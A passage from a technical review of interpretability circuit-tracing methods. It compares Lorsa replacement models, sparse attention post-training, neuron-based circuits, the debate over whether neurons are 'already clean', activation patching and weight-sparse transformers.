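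The QK side is less settled. Scores got worse when the team gave each head a small QK circuit, so they had 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama share each circuit. He et al. acknowledge that this casts doubt on whether the heads can be understood separately. Most of the heads were also inactive. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the package page for the team's training library, links to later work that attributes such dead units to the low-rank structure of attention outputs and proposes a different initialisation.

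### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. If we add error vectors for a single prompt, as in the local replacement model, each layer becomes

$$\tilde{x}_c^{\ell} = x_c^{\ell} + \hat{o}_c^{\ell} + e_{c,\,attn}^{\ell}, \qquad x_c^{\ell+1} = \tilde{x}_c^{\ell} + \hat{y}_c^{\ell} + e_{c,\,MLP}^{\ell},$$

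where $\hat{y}_c^\ell$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output. Every active Lorsa head can then be a node. With the Lorsa patterns frozen, a feature's effect on a Lorsa head is its activation times the attention weight times the dot product of two vectors. Edges therefore stay linear, which they do not in Kamath and colleagues' SAE graphs, and information can't pass through a hidden chain of heads.

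The Qwen3-1.7B graphs that Lin and colleagues added to Neuronpedia, including one for the Dallas prompt, show Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle displays the texts on which the head is most active and its z pattern, which shows which token the information came from. The page also lists the features that contributed most to the head's attention score, both singly and in query-key pairs.

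The extra detail adds a source of error. The standard method uses the model's own attention layers with frozen patterns, so it makes no reconstruction error there, but a complete replacement model has error nodes for attention as well as for the MLPs. Kamath and colleagues gave up similar designs for this reason. Neuronpedia's release page, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, lists no replacement scores for the Qwen graphs, so users would need to measure how much of each graph comes from errors before relying on it.

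### Making the model's own attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the dictionary. They continue training a finished model until its heads use very few links between tokens. Each possible link gets a gate $A_{c,c'}$ that is either 0 or 1, drawn at random with a probability that depends on the query and key vectors $q_c$ and $k_{c'}$:

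$$A_{c,c'} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\!\left(\sigma(q_c^{T}k_{c'})\right), \qquad \text{weight used} = A_{c,c'}\,\alpha_{c,c'}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit $\tau$ on the model's prediction loss $CE$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(CE-\tau)\Big],$$

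where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. When the loss exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below it, $\lambda$ falls and more gates close.

GPT-2 used 0.22% of its links, about 5 of the 2,080 possible links per head in a 64-token text. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%, or roughly one link per token in each head. The loss limits were slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo. A rise of 0.04 lowers the typical probability given to the correct token by about 4%.

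Draye and colleagues' circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on test tasks. In attribution graphs made with CLTs, fewer heads carried each edge, which made the responsible heads easier to identify.

However, these circuits come from the altered model. The extra training may have replaced a diffuse computation with a simpler one that gives nearly the same predictions, in which case the new circuit would poorly describe how the original model works.

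According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the method's main limitation is that it requires this extra training. A researcher can check for the problem by repeating the key interventions on the original model.

### What each method requires

To use Kamath and colleagues' method, an outsider needs residual-stream SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, plus code for the head loadings and feature pairs. The Gemma Scope project has published such SAEs for Gemma 2, and the LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* already uses them to study the QK and OV circuits of one layer. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models encode token positions by rotating the query and key vectors, so $W_{QK}$ changes with the distance between two tokens, and the code has to use the version that matches each pair's distance. Kamath and colleagues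 have invited others to add attention to the open-source graph library and interface.

A group needs only a browser to use a complete replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B. For any other model, it would have to train Lorsa for every layer as well as the transcoders. OpenMOSS's Llamascopium library can train both and spread the work over many GPUs. Each Lorsa output depends on earlier tokens, so training needs whole passages of text, and the program can't shuffle individual tokens as it can for transcoders.

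He et al. do not state the computing time in their main text, but it can be estimated from the numbers they report. Lorsa for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the model. At 6 operations per parameter per token, one pass over 800 million tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 44 H100-hours at half the GPU's maximum speed. If the run fell as far short of the ideal as CLT-Forge's did, it would take about 300 H100-hours. Each layer can be trained separately, which requires about 6 GB of memory per layer, not counting activations.

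Sparse post-training works with existing kinds of dictionary, but it has to come before the rest of the pipeline. The group must fine-tune the model, preferably on text like its original training data, which many developers of open-weight models do not publish. For OLMo, whose data is public, Draye and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Transcoders trained on the original model may no longer fit the altered one, so the group will probably need to train new ones. Draye and colleagues plan to use sparse post-training in CLT-Forge, which still freezes attention patterns.

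Qwen3-1.7B is the obvious model for comparing methods because it has public PLTs, CLTs and Lorsa modules. A researcher could trace the same prompts with and without Lorsa, then test whether intervening on the features that supposedly direct a head's attention changes its attention pattern in the original model.

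## Can circuits be traced without training a dictionary?

Researchers can trace circuits without a dictionary by using the model's own neurons, attention heads or MLP layers as the nodes of a graph. They can also train a new model whose circuits are easy to read. In 2026, several teams argued that single neurons work much better than most of the field had assumed, though other researchers dispute how readable neurons are.

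### The model's own neurons as nodes

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. These contributions add up exactly to the layer's output, so a graph of neurons needs no error nodes, and its replacement score before pruning would always be 1. The score therefore can't show whether neurons are better units than transcoder features. The comparison depends on how many neurons a graph needs and whether people can understand them.

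Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic included neurons in their 2025 methods paper only as a baseline, and selected them by thresholding their activations. This is a weak test of neuron circuits, because a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the Anthropic team did not run the obvious comparison, which would keep the attribution method and replace only the transcoder features with neurons.

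Arora's team tested neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 to test it. The prompts in each pair differ in whether a noun is singular or plural.

To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured $m$, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs:

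$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the result for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with all the neurons fixed. If these are 4 and 0, a circuit that gives 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. The team also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others running. They call this second measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph. Its ideal value is 0.

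Two changes made the neuron circuits small. The first was to treat the values before an MLP's final matrix as its neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on those values. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, and the new circuits were about 100 times smaller.

The second change was a better attribution method. The earlier standard, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by the average gradient along the way. Averaging helps because the gradient at one point can give the wrong estimate. Suppose $m$ stays at 0 until an activation passes 1, then rises with it. Moving the activation from 0 to 3 raises $m$ by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so using that gradient alone would give an estimate of zero. The team's version took ten backward passes, and such estimates can be noisy in deep models.

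They replaced it with RelP, which needs one backward pass. RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation, as circuit tracing does, but it also has to deal with the nonlinear step inside each neuron. In Llama, a neuron's activation is

$$h = g\,\sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two different linear readings of the residual stream and $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats $\sigma(g)$ as a constant. That leaves a product of $g$ and $u$, and an ordinary gradient would credit each of them with the full activation. With $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, for example, $h$ is about 5.3, but the two credits would add up to 10.6. RelP halves both, so that the total is right. The edges are still approximations, whereas a transcoder feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its preactivation.

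With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about the same size. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each of which can be a separate node at every token. Arora and colleagues got similar results without the paired prompts, which matters because most real prompts have no natural counterpart.

Their results on edges are less encouraging. They ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept the strongest, but needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness, far more than anyone could read. The comparison also used SAEs, so it doesn't show whether neurons match transcoders. The task, subject-verb agreement, is also a simple one.

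### The Dallas prompt again, with neurons

The same team then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 that were responsible for at least 0.5% of the total logit value of the five most likely next tokens. They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

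The groups match the ones Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is notable because the model and the kind of unit are different. However, the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out more than nine tenths of the circuit. Their interventions are better evidence. They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, and this changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

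Changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. The neuron's description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

All this required no dictionary training, and Transluce had already published descriptions of Llama's neurons. For a model without published descriptions, describing 459,000 neurons would cost about $460 at the rate Patel and colleagues paid for their labels, a tenth of a cent per feature. A neuron's positive and negative activations often have different meanings, and describing them separately would double the cost. A group could instead describe only the neurons in its graphs.

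A smaller experiment in the exploratory LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* points to the same conclusion. In Gemma 2 2B, typical neurons were active on 10–25% of tokens, which is not very sparse. Neurons with a high product of activation and gradient behaved in a more structured way, but they could still look polysemantic on a single prompt.

### "Neural networks are already clean"

A small circuit of neurons is of limited use if most neurons are hard to understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this old worry, which he had helped to establish, is largely mistaken. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

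Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. He explains many other cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related things as training proceeds. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

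For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and the audit treats these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata says that including weaker activations tends to add related meanings. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Errors can also make a neuron look messier than it is. One tool's analysis of the Titanic neuron used only the preceding text, so many of the "unrelated jobs" it listed were cases where the next word was "boat". He warns against relying on any single score and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

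The Hindustan Times reports a second estimate, for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, the figure for interpretable neurons in the same model was 1.7%.

It is tempting to read these numbers as a rise from 1.7% to 70% or 90%, but they measure different things:

| Estimate | Model | What was counted | Standard |
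|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | An automatic description predicts the activations well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 sampled neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles | The pole has one main job, with related offshoots allowed |

A neuron could easily have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, because the language model of the time described it poorly or because the neuron often fires weakly for other reasons. The GPT-2 XL comparison at least keeps the model fixed. Chance variation in a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way, so the change of standard is the main problem. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work a solid contribution but also says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

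### Tests of the claim, and the doubts

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more demanding tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. On ordinary text, neurons therefore affect its predictions mostly when they fire strongly, which is also when they are easiest to describe.

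AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the passages it had to rule out were random texts, so a rough idea of the subject might often have been enough. A harder test switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

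Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. They accept that some are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs but simple from its output, and its automatic description does not mention "John". Neuron labels used for tracing should therefore describe what the neuron adds as well as what activates it.

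They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. A neuron graph of factual recall may therefore be too large to understand as a whole, even if its parts are readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in practical tests, neurons used without additional training steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

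Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided, with one OpenAI employee thinking it might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, which is relevant when weighing praise from its staff. Dean Ball, another enthusiast at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might well be wrong, or might be right about the neurons but wrong about their implications.

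Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that the labels are incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires with a neuron for socks, and nobody would learn this from either label. The Goodfire ablation doesn't rule this out, because a rare but important combination would barely affect the average loss.

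*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internals, and thinks the essay misleads the public about the field's progress.

Hilton's complaint and Cammarata's percentages are compatible, because knowing the main role of 90% of the neurons would not explain how they work together. The 100,000 edges in Arora's agreement circuits suggest how much would remain to be explained. The narrower conclusion for circuit tracing is that neurons should be a standard baseline, since they require no dictionary training and the old reasons for dismissing them now look weaker.

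### Patching heads and layers

Older methods use larger parts of the model as nodes, typically whole attention heads and MLP layers. The basic technique, activation patching, starts with two prompts that have different answers, such as the Dallas prompt and the same prompt about Oakland. The researcher runs the model on the Oakland prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the Dallas run. If "Austin" becomes much more likely, that component carries information that contributes to the difference between the two answers.

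Patching measures real effects in the original model, but each component needs a separate run. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so patching them all takes 156 runs. Testing all the connections is much slower because there are 32,491 of them, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. If $a_c$ is a component's output on the first prompt and $a'_c$ its output on the second, the estimate is

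$$\text{effect}_c \approx (a_c - a'_c)^{T}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a'_c}.$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections between components, using the gradient at the input of the receiving component. As with neurons, both methods can fail when the gradient at one point is close to zero but the full change has a large effect. EAP-IG, introduced by Michael Hanna and others, therefore averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. It needs a few more passes, but far fewer than patching every edge.

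In 2023, Wang and colleagues described the best-known circuit of this kind, which GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name.

A graph of heads and layers is small, but it shows only where a computation happens. Wang's team had to run further experiments to work out what each head does. An MLP layer is even harder to interpret, since a single node may contain thousands of neurons doing different things. On the Dallas prompt, such a graph might show that a middle MLP layer matters, but not that Texas is involved.

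The result also depends on the second prompt. Comparing Dallas with Oakland would hide whatever the two prompts have in common, including the components that detect a request for a capital.

Unlike standard attribution graphs, which freeze attention patterns, patching can change a head's queries and keys and so reveal why the head's attention moved. A researcher could combine the two approaches by using patching to find the layers and heads that matter, then looking at neurons or transcoder features only there.

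### Models trained to be readable

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by training models with simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed nodes by fixing them at their average activations, until only those needed for the task were left.

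One task is to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark. A person can follow the whole algorithm, which is rarely true of an attribution graph. At the same prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

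A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model with the same ability. In the forum post *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team doubts that the method will ever train frontier models directly. It mainly hopes to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn general lessons from it.

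Circuits traced in a sparse model also explain only that model, so this method cannot yet show how Gemma or Llama reached an answer. The team has preliminary results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but such a link would raise the same doubts about faithfulness as a transcoder.

### Choosing between them

| Nodes | Up-front cost | Size of graph | Readability | Evidence of faithfulness |
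|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | Tens to thousands of GPU-hours, or none with a public set | Tens to hundreds of nodes after pruning | Often good, though grouping takes work | Interventions support parts of many graphs; error nodes hide other parts |
| Neurons | No training; descriptions may cost hundreds of dollars | About 200 nodes for verb agreement, 257 for the Dallas question | Disputed | Nearly perfect score on verb agreement in the original model; little on harder tasks |
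| Heads and MLP layers | None, but a second prompt is needed | Often a few dozen nodes | Poor without further experiments | Direct tests in the original model, relative to the chosen pair of prompts |
| Parts of a weight-sparse model | Training a new model at 100 to 1,000 times the usual cost | Often a dozen or so nodes | Very good on simple tasks | Strong for the sparse model, preliminary for any other |

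Neurons are most useful for models that have no public transcoders, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Training transcoders for that model would involve petabytes of activations, but a neuron graph requires only the model, its gradients and descriptions of the neurons in it. A researcher with access to the model through NDIF could in principle build one. Neurons also suit mixture-of-experts models, where it is unclear how to design a transcoder, although the graph still wouldn't explain why the router selects particular experts.

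Gemma 2 2B already has both PLTs and CLTs, so tracing the same prompts on it with neurons would take very few resources. It would also compare neurons with transcoders under the same attribution method, which neither Anthropic's paper nor Arora's does.
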